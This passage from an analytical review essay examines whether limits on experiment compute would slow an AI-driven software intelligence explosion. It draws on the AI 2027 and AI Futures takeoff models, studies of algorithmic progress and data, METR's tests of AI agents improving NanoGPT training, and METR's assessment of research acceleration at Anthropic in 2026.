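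Another reader thought that weaker AI systems would already have sped up research considerably before full automation. Davidson and Houlden had simulated this too, with the speed-up building gradually over five years, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. This rise is not evidence that a gradual start makes an explosion more likely. A gradual start would use up the easy improvements sooner, and with unchanged parameters the explosion would have been slower. Davidson explained that the gradual version begins earlier, so it also starts with higher returns and more room for improvement.

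### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems become superintelligent within a few years. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the numbers behind the scenario's final stages. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next on fixed hardware, then divides by how much AI speeds up the work. It doesn't use a formula for research effort.

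The first milestone is a superhuman coder, an AI that matches the best human programmer, works 30 times as fast, and can run as 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard in all research work. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, measured on a logarithmic scale. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead in every kind of thinking.

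| Milestone | Pace of software progress (humans alone = 1) | Years humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Forecast with AI, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.16 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

Assuming no growth in training compute, the median forecast for the whole sequence is about one year. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence would run from June 2027 to after 2100.

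Compute affects the model mainly through the speed-up of 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland use an informal poll that asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% of their current pace. Frontier research probably depends more on compute, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%. If everyone at a company thought 30 times faster, each person would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that research would then speed up about 7 times, which is 22% of the thirtyfold gain. With thirty times as many researchers, all as good as the company's best, the total speed-up rises to about 26, after allowing for the similarity of their ideas.

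A Cobb-Douglas function gives a drop to 40% if compute has a weight of 0.4, close to the 0.5 that Davidson and Houlden use. The result is sensitive to the 40% guess. With the poll's original 60%, faster thinking alone would speed up research by a factor of about 14. If a tenth of the compute left only 20% of the pace, the factor would be less than three, and the two stages after the superhuman AI researcher would together take more than a year instead of less than six months.

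The higher speed-ups, 250 and 2,000, depend on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn a lot from them. In the survey of eight people that Davidson also cites, respondents thought that a company would progress about three times faster if all its researchers had the taste of its best one instead of its median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland extend this beyond the human range with two more steps of the same size, which make progress ten times faster and raise the speed-up from 25 to 250.

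The models set no limit on what better research taste can achieve with a fixed amount of compute. If compute capped the pace of progress at 30 times that of humans alone, the models' median figures would imply almost four years from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. A cap of six times would imply 19 years.

### Amdahl's law and the value of better experiments

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* refers to the rule, also invoked by Lambert, that the steps AI can't shorten limit the speed of research as a whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this confuses the speed of each step with the value of the result. Suppose running experiments takes half the time and AI can't shorten that half. If AI chooses experiments that are five times as valuable, progress still becomes at least five times faster.

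This answers the simple version of the objection, but it leaves open how much more valuable an experiment can become once researchers stop picking failures. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that taste could eventually improve at least a thousandfold, because they see no sign that its benefits level off among the best human researchers. But nobody has observed whether this pattern continues beyond the human range.

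Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast also applies its methods inconsistently. They get the speed-up of 5 for a superhuman coder by multiplying guesses about separate benefits, such as smaller experiments and less wasted compute. The same method gives 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, the next milestone, but they reject that as too high and rely on surveys instead. Because the method overshoots so badly for the researcher, it gives little support to their estimate for the coder.

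### The AI Futures Model: taste outside the bottleneck

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced the forecast with a single model of the whole process, which they describe in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It has a CES function for the rate at which a company gets through experiments:

X = [γ · (K^0.65)^ρ + (1 − γ) · (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

L is coding labor only, from people and AI systems. The powers 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns to adding more experiments or coders in parallel. The value of ρ corresponds to a σ of about 0.87, so coders and compute are mild complements. The modelers set these values partly from polls asking researchers about having much more or much less compute, or unlimited coding labor. They estimate that unlimited coding labor would speed up research somewhere between 2 and 201 times, a range that includes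 both a severe bottleneck and almost none.

Software efficiency then grows according to

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) · T · X

T is research taste. It multiplies the whole CES function, so doubling taste doubles research effort even with the same chips and coders. The ceiling on coding labor doesn't apply to taste, so an explosion remains possible in this model even though σ is below one, which would normally rule it out unless past discoveries made new ones easier.

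If coding labor has reached its ceiling and compute is frozen, progress accelerates only when taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Let m be the percentage by which taste rises when software efficiency, S, rises by 1%. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(m − β), so progress accelerates only when m exceeds β. With Lifland's median values, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so each doubling of AI's contribution to the pace of research takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations.

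Compute also grows in the full model. Lifland's simulations give a 26% chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because a company with abundant AI labor could switch to research that needs less compute.

The main doubt about the model is whether taste can be extrapolated far beyond the human range. The modelers assume that the top 0.1% of human researchers get 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher, and that an AI system three times as far above the median would get about 50 times as much. Their extrapolation has some support from a survey of 12 people, whose answers suggested that taste rises at a steady rate up to the best researchers, and they also set an upper limit on taste. But the survey can't show whether this trend continues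 above the human range, where the explosion takes place.

### Revisions in 2026

The original version multiplied a company's accumulated training compute by its current software efficiency, which wrongly assumed that each new algorithm also improved training the company had already done. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* corrects this, so that a better algorithm only helps with calculations made after its discovery. The paper compares a company whose compute is frozen with one whose compute is cut to a tenth and then frozen. The cut applies equally to experiments, AI researchers and training runs. In the median case, it makes the rest of the takeoff about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

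So compute remains very important in this model, even though better taste in choosing experiments can overcome the bottleneck. Choosing experiments well is worth much less to a company that can run only a tenth as many. In Davidson and Houlden's model, which leaves out the compute for final training runs, cutting both experiments and AI researchers to a tenth would initially make progress only about four times slower.

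The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added the correction to the main model, which made fast takeoffs less likely. But Lifland also raised the estimates for taste, after AI systems improved faster than expected in early results from an evaluation. By a rough calculation that leaves everything else unchanged, each doubling would now take about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20%. Kokotajlo expects taste to improve faster still, and with his estimate the doublings would speed up, so whether the same equations predict an explosion can depend on whose estimate is used.

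### Where the models disagree

The table compares the four models. It gives the returns to AI labor with compute held fixed. For the AI 2027 forecast, the forecasters later calculated these returns from its numbers. For the AI Futures Model, the table gives the equivalent quantity, m/β.

| Model | How labor and compute combine | Compute weight or σ | Returns to labor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
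| Eth and Davidson, March 2025 | Labor only, compute constant | σ = 1 | Probably above 1 | Software explosion plausible, within months |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Separate estimates of speed-ups | Weight of about 0.4 implied | 2.8, later 1.6 | About one year from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | Cobb-Douglas | σ = 1, weight 0.5 | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 57% chance of three years of progress in one |
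| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | CES for coding and compute, multiplied by taste | σ of about 0.87 | 0.8 | 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding, with compute growing |

The outcomes aren't directly comparable, because the models start at different points and only the last one lets compute grow. The returns are easier to compare, and most of the differences between them have little to do with compute.

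Kokotajlo and Lifland give compute a similar weight to Davidson and Houlden. The two pairs differ mainly over how much new capabilities are worth. To allow for models becoming more capable, Davidson and Houlden double their estimate of the returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that isn't nearly enough, since some algorithms can do things that older ones could never have done with any amount of compute.

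The AI Futures Project attributes most of the drop between the AI 2027 forecast and the AI Futures Model to another change, a lower estimate of how quickly AI systems improve at research taste. It based this estimate on how quickly they had progressed through the human range on various tests. The new model predicted a superhuman coder about five years later than the old one, but only one of those years came from adding experiment compute to the model. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

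Compute matters more in the disagreement with Ho and Whitfill, whose calculation from OpenAI's budget puts the returns to labor at 0.3 with compute frozen. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Davidson and Houlden assume that software improves 16-fold a year, doubling every three months, because they count gains in capability as well. Using that pace in Ho and Whitfill's calculation raises the returns to 0.8. Lowering the weight on compute from 0.67 to 0.5 raises them further, to 1.3, close to Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. The pace of software progress explains more of the gap than the weight on compute does, but both changes are needed to get above one.

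The largest effect of compute depends on an assumption that none of the modelers tested. They either set σ to one or let better research taste bypass the compute bottleneck. If the AI Futures Model counted taste as another kind of labor inside the CES function, the 2- to 201-fold limit would apply to everything AI researchers do. With compute fixed, progress could still accelerate for a while, but no run could end in a lasting explosion.

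## Experiments on algorithms: does progress depend on scale?

The simulation models treat algorithmic efficiency as a multiplier that works equally well on any amount of training compute. But some algorithms help mainly in large training runs. If much of past progress came from such algorithms, part of it was due to the growth of compute and would have stopped if compute had stopped growing. Researchers can check this by retraining models with old algorithms.

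### Retesting a decade of improvements

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that the training compute language models need for a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced its modern components, such as the optimizer or the method of encoding word order, with older ones, one at a time. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, which is its error in predicting text.

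Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, gives 21.7, but the fully modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. For improvements they didn't test, Gundlach and colleagues used other researchers' estimates: about 2 for networks that activate only some of their parts at a time, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. This brings the total to about 76. The figure they wanted to explain is 290 times larger.

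They then trained both designs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). The Transformer's advantage grew as the models got better. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. Replacing four of the Transformer's components with older versions barely changed how fast it improved with size, so those components help about as much at any scale.

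Above a floor that no model can get below, loss falls by a steady percentage each time compute grows tenfold. In these experiments, it fell by about 19% for the modern Transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The LSTM therefore needs more and more extra compute to keep up. By these figures, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, which gives this breakdown:

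| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of total progress |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, the shares are fractions of the total doublings in efficiency. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into bigger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind corrected this, finding that the amount of training data should grow as fast as the model. Following the older advice wastes little compute in small models but a lot in very large ones, so the gain from this better balance also depends on scale.

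The total is much less certain than the breakdown, because the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, with the curves still matching the experiments at one point, the total could be anywhere from 485 to almost 36,000. In either case, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress. The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs.

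### What scale dependence means when compute is frozen

The deliberately extreme formula from the theory section, C = min(A, T) · T, shows how scale dependence can distort measurements. Researchers usually assume that capability is A · T, so they divide capability by training compute to get A. Here, once A is above T, that division gives T. If training compute triples every year, algorithms then appear to improve threefold a year even if nobody has improved them. If compute stops growing, capability does too, and better algorithms can't raise it.

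In a more realistic example, Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that share one design but use more compute each year. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. Any part of the measured threefold annual progress that arises this way would disappear if compute stopped growing, so estimates of returns to research that include it are too high for that situation.

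A company with frozen compute could still gain a lot from new algorithms if it has enough compute to use the scale-dependent ones. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply that the algorithms invented from 2012 to 2023 would have made training about 20 times as efficient for a company stuck throughout with training runs of 10^16 calculations, but more than 3,000 times as efficient for a company stuck throughout at 2023 scale. Most of the larger company's gain would have come in one jump when the Transformer appeared in 2017. Future gains at a frozen scale depend on how many algorithms that work at that scale remain undiscovered or, in terms of the formula, whether A is still well below T. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly concludes that scale dependence can be part of a plausible argument either for or against a software intelligence explosion.

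Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may also have found mostly algorithms suited to large scale because the companies were scaling up, and that they might find other kinds if compute stopped growing. Economists call this directed technical change.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides some evidence on whether algorithmic progress depends on scale. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) found that the early records mostly used techniques already known elsewhere, but that most records since January 2025 seem to be original. Training time has fallen by 57% since that month, so speed has roughly doubled each year. METR estimates that all the records together took about 1,650 hours of work, which is less than one person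 would do in a year, but this leaves out most of the background research and discussion.

So people can find improvements quickly when they aim for them at a small, fixed scale. But the contest rewards speed on particular chips, and some of the gains come from using those chips better rather than from needing fewer calculations. A company also might not be able to keep improving a much larger model in the same way.

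### How much of the progress is better data

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho questions whether anyone has measured software progress well enough to explain it. Published estimates of yearly progress in the first and longest stage of training run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold, including their error ranges. Ho's best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

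The range is so wide because few models have both a known amount of training compute and scores that researchers can compare across years. The methods also rely on doubtful assumptions. For example, one of Ho's earlier papers assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

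Ho illustrates the puzzle with GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in that time, yet the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. Scale dependence is one possible explanation. Another is that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data.

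Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Llama 2, from 2023, learned mostly from ordinary web pages, whereas the 2025 model Qwen3 also saw large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by comparing advances in model design since GPT-2 with advances in public datasets. But they warn against concluding that all the work on models in those years mattered much less than the work on data.

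Gundlach and colleagues' experiments can't settle this, because they measured every model's loss on the same dataset. Better data helps a model with the tasks people care about, but it may not make the model better at predicting a fixed sample of web text.

If data explains much of the progress, the effect of a compute freeze depends on where the better data comes from. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text gave a one-time boost. Data for later stages of training, such as practice tasks with automatic grading, may be easier to expand, and AI systems could do much of the work of creating it, though that also takes compute.

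Some gains from data also help companies behind the frontier more than those at it. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That is a large efficiency gain by the usual definition, but it required BERT to exist already. A company at the frontier can use this method to make its current capabilities cheaper and so run more AI researchers, but copying a model doesn't by itself produce a better one.

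Ho's strongest evidence against a tight link between algorithmic progress and scale is that capabilities improved in the year before the review without much growth in training compute. Under the extreme formula, that could happen only if companies still had algorithms to find at their current scale. But their experiment compute was still growing, so this is weaker evidence about what would happen if all compute stopped growing.

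### What past discoveries cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to discover 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. The estimates cover the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 calculations on one machine with eight chips. At its rated speed, a single H100 could do that in about eleven hours. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no calculations, because they produce the same results more efficiently and researchers only have to check that they run well on many chips. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with no more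 than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

For the innovations that did need substantial compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If researchers always had to test ideas at some fixed fraction of frontier scale, that amount would have grown as fast as the compute for frontier training runs, which grew four- to fivefold a year. This is some of the best evidence against the claim that only near-frontier experiments matter. But even 2.5-fold growth would be a problem during a compute freeze if new ideas needed it. If the trend continues, a typical innovation of this kind will take 10^24 calculations by 2028, which would keep 1,000 H100s busy for almost two weeks. However, researchers may be using more compute simply because they have more.

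These figures cover only what successful papers reported, which is their main weakness. They leave out failed ideas, innovations that companies keep secret, and most of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in bigger models. In the optimizer example at the start, Barnett's method might count the forty small runs but leave out the two confirming runs, which used ten times as much compute.

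This may explain why a University of Chicago team reached a different conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the team found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The Transformer can support either view, because its inventors needed one machine, but establishing how valuable it would become took much larger runs.

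Researchers similarly disagree over how well small tests predict large results. Later studies traced the mistaken advice of 2020 partly to the use of small models, so a small-scale error misdirected the training of much larger models. However, Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper improvement with models trained in three days on eight older chips. With enough AI researchers, a company could measure such slopes for thousands of candidate designs. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which two designs to compare, and they point out that some algorithms might make small models worse and help only large ones. Researchers who relied on small tests would probably discard these algorithms.

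### A forecast that assumes a compute bottleneck

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates how long a compute shortage would delay AI progress if that progress depended only on experiments. It uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. If past trends continued, AI systems would complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability by 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach that point in 2033. The delay for 80% reliability would be seven years.

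Under that assumption, a complete freeze would eventually stop algorithmic efficiency from growing. The evidence for the assumption is that compute and task length have both grown steadily since 2019. But the number of researchers has also grown steadily, so we can't tell from these trends which input was responsible for the longer tasks.

The authors also checked how task length depends on training compute within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In each family, the models differ in size but share algorithms. Task length rose with compute at a similar rate in both. This supports the forecast's treatment of training compute, but it doesn't test whether researchers could make progress without more experiments. The similar rates also fit Gundlach and colleagues' finding that differences between Transformers are worth about the same at any scale. If newer algorithms depended strongly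 on scale, the rates could easily have differed.

### AI agents with a fixed budget

Researchers have begun to test directly what happens when AI systems take over the thinking, which evidence from past research can't show. METR had six AI models try to beat an 86-second record in the NanoGPT speedrun. Each worked on its own for up to five days and could spend up to $10,000, including on running the model and renting 32 H100s for experiments.

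GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR repeated the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, cutting training time by about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1%. Progress was quickest at the start and mostly levelled off after a few thousand dollars had been spent.

From interviews with two leading contestants, METR then estimated that each 1% improvement would have taken people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. The four models that made real progress therefore matched people up to budgets of $600 to $3,300, which METR calls their expenditure horizons. Above those budgets, people would have been the better investment. These figures depend on METR's rough guess at the cost of human work. If a 1% improvement takes only $1,000 of human work, the horizons of the two best models fall below $200.

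The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about half of the speedup from GPT-5.5 and 60% of that from Opus 4.8. The agents mostly adjusted settings, and some of their changes worked only for this exact target. The maintainer thought the work would be less useful for other models.

The agents ran many experiments, which made up about 70–90% of most agents' costs. GPT-5.5 alone tried about 650 variants. The two contestants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one told METR: "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." More experiments didn't make up for the agents' lack of good ideas. The contest is a poor test of whether good ideas can make up for a lack of experiments, because each training run takes less than two minutes.

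Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for quick gains that soon fade. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but reaches only the lower branches. Let h be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach. After an amount H of human searching and M of agent searching, the share that nobody has found is

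h · e^(−H − M) + (1 − h) · e^(−H)

If h is 0.3, the agent leaves 70% of the improvements for people to find, no matter how long it searches or how many copies run. Only a better model can find a larger share, so each new generation brings another burst of progress. For AI progress to sustain itself, each generation must find enough improvements to make the next generation's gain larger than its own.

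This model leaves out experiment compute, so the levelling off in METR's test isn't evidence of a compute bottleneck. The levelling off does suggest a problem with forecasts that treat a million AI researchers as a million units of research labor. If they all reach the same branches, the effective supply of labor may be much smaller.

Other agents have achieved larger gains, mostly on work that people had optimized less thoroughly. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on improving the training of a small model, using one H100 and about five minutes per test. It tried around 700 changes and kept 20, which together cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements when tuning the model by hand, but didn't consider them groundbreaking. In January 2026, a system called TTT-Discover made a routine used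 in the protein-prediction program AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human version.

Later stages of training show signs of progress too. According to the newsletter *Welcome to August 4, 2026* (2026), an agent called Locus beat human experts on the harder version of a test in which agents have ten hours on an H100 to improve an existing model. The test is closer to how companies now develop models than a NanoGPT record is, but it still uses little compute.

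Whether such gains carry over to larger models depends on the kind of improvement. Code changes that don't alter the results of the calculations are the most likely to carry over. Google's AlphaEvolve agent sped up an important routine in the training of its Gemini models by 23% in 2025, and nobody had to train a large model to confirm that the routine gave the right answers. The same newsletter reports that agents from Asari AI made two large Chinese models run up to 16% faster. Researchers can do this kind of work with few experiments, but the maximum speed of a given chip limits the gains.

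Changes to how a model learns are less predictable. The best example of one that carried over to a larger model is Muon, an optimizer that human contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun developed in 2024. It cut training time there by 21%, and the developers of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, later adopted it. Cunningham and Shetty describe the agents' contributions to the contest as shallow by comparison, and METR's test includes no trials on larger models.

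These results may already be out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* notes that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which are newer than the models in the study. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends than Opus 4.8 did. If newer models also have better ideas, they will find more improvements before their progress levels off.

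### A trial that varies researchers and chips separately

None of these tests measures σ, because none varied labor and compute independently. Cunningham and colleagues describe the ideal trial, in which a company would randomly assign different amounts of labor and compute to its research teams. The differences in the teams' progress would show how much more of one input helps when the other stays the same. Random assignment would solve the main problem with company data, which is that labor and compute have grown together for a decade.

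The amounts would have to differ a lot. The table shows how much more research effort a team would produce if it added labor but kept the same compute, according to the CES function with equal weights.

| σ | Labor doubled | Labor multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 |

Doubling the labor would produce almost the same result whether compute is a severe bottleneck or labor can easily substitute for it. Random differences between teams would hide a gap that small. With a hundred times the labor, even a rough measurement could be enough to distinguish the two cases, but no company will expand a team from 100 people to 10,000 for an experiment.

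Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest using AI systems as the additional labor, which would be much cheaper and would also test the kind of labor that automation would multiply. But if the agents stopped finding improvements early, as they did in METR's test, the company would have to work out whether they had run out of ideas or of compute for experiments. Giving some of the teams more compute would help answer that.

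An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The third answer would show how much effort larger teams waste on duplicated work. Comparing the first two would give a good idea of the weight on compute at today's mix of researchers and compute. But as the table shows, managers would have to give extremely precise answers to reveal much about σ. Asking about a hundredfold increase would avoid this problem, but no manager has experienced one.

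The simpler trial that Ho and Whitfill propose varies only compute budgets. They also propose testing how well methods from small runs work in large ones. The two experiments complement each other, because a team with little compute might report as many improvements as teams with more, even if most of them would fail at full scale. Checking that requires near-frontier training runs, which only a few companies can afford.

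A trial would also have to last long enough for teams to adapt to having fewer chips, or its estimate of σ could be too low. Teams at the same company share ideas, so those with few chips could benefit from what the others learned, which would make compute seem less important than it is.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a randomized trial among the data they would like companies to produce. The only estimate of substitutability they cited was Whitfill and Wu's, which was inconclusive.

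METR has informally compared agents using 32 chips in its NanoGPT test with agents using eight in earlier versions, the one comparison of this kind it has made. With 32 chips, agents spent less time waiting for results, used their thinking budget about twice as fast, and seemed to try slightly more ambitious experiments. Repeating these runs with randomly chosen numbers of chips and agents would give a first experimental estimate of σ, though only for models that train in under two minutes.

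## Observation inside AI companies in 2026

Nobody has published the results of such a trial. But during 2026, AI systems took over a growing share of the research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and METR went there to measure the effect. Its assessment is the closest look so far at how AI progress changes when research labor multiplies. It can't isolate the role of experiment compute, though, because Anthropic was buying chips rapidly throughout this period.

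### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time evaluators working inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

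Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. The unreleased models raised the estimate, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI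 in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's earlier estimate without the newest of them was about 1.7.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. This is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

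The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI contributed 0.8 of the 2, or 40% of current progress. The rest came from whatever drove progress before, including more staff and chips.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information could help other developers speed up. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

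The redactions cover evidence relevant to the dispute over compute. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks but could not describe them. That leaves a general conclusion, reported in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a critique discussed below, reports that METR saw no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months.

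That forecast is about a company that keeps buying chips. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company whose compute spending grows this fast can expect no shortage of experiments, even if experiments and thinking are strong complements.

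### Did reasoning models arrive late at Anthropic?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes an explanation for the acceleration that doesn't involve AI researchers. On the ordinary Epoch index, the pace of frontier progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, by about the same factor. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI.

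METR's account is compatible with this, since it gives factors other than AI a large role in late 2025. METR argues that AI is the main reason the pace is still high a year later. But OpenAI's pace also stayed high after 2024, when coding agents were much weaker, so a lasting increase doesn't by itself show that AI assistance is behind it. METR may have had better reasons that Anthropic redacted. The 1.4 for all developers combined is also consistent with one company catching up, though METR suggests other explanations, such as Anthropic's earlier scores being too low.

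I doubt that either explanation is sufficient alone. Anthropic's researchers clearly do more with AI than they did a year ago, and I would be surprised if none of that had improved the models.

### From a faster pace to labor uplift

Progress depends on chips as well as researchers, so if AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that. The usual method for calculating the researchers' speedup comes from *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay by Ryan Greenblatt. Anthropic had just reported that its staff felt four times as productive with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Greenblatt asked what would follow if that were literally true.

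Greenblatt uses "four times as productive" to mean that AI benefits the company as much as if its employees did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. This is what labor uplift means here. Hiring four times as many people would help much less. Doing last week's tasks four times as fast is also worth less, because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the trouble.

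Greenblatt's formula for the pace of algorithmic progress is the Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of 0.45 on compute:

pace = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, a fourfold uplift makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55). Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which AI researchers don't affect. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast (⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓). Doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 5.3 times.

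Greenblatt didn't believe the fourfold figure and guessed that the true uplift in April was about 1.55-fold, enough to speed up overall progress by a little under 20%. He is unsure of the weights and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible. Over that range, the uplift needed to double overall progress runs from 3.7-fold to 21-fold. Anthropic had said that doubling would take about ten times the uplift it observed, or roughly fortyfold. Under Greenblatt's formula, that implies a labor weight of only 0.25, unless the company just meant that its survey answers were inflated.

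In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backward from METR's finding to estimate the labor uplift. If overall progress doubled because of software, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Cotra gives labor and compute equal weight, so the labor uplift must be the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

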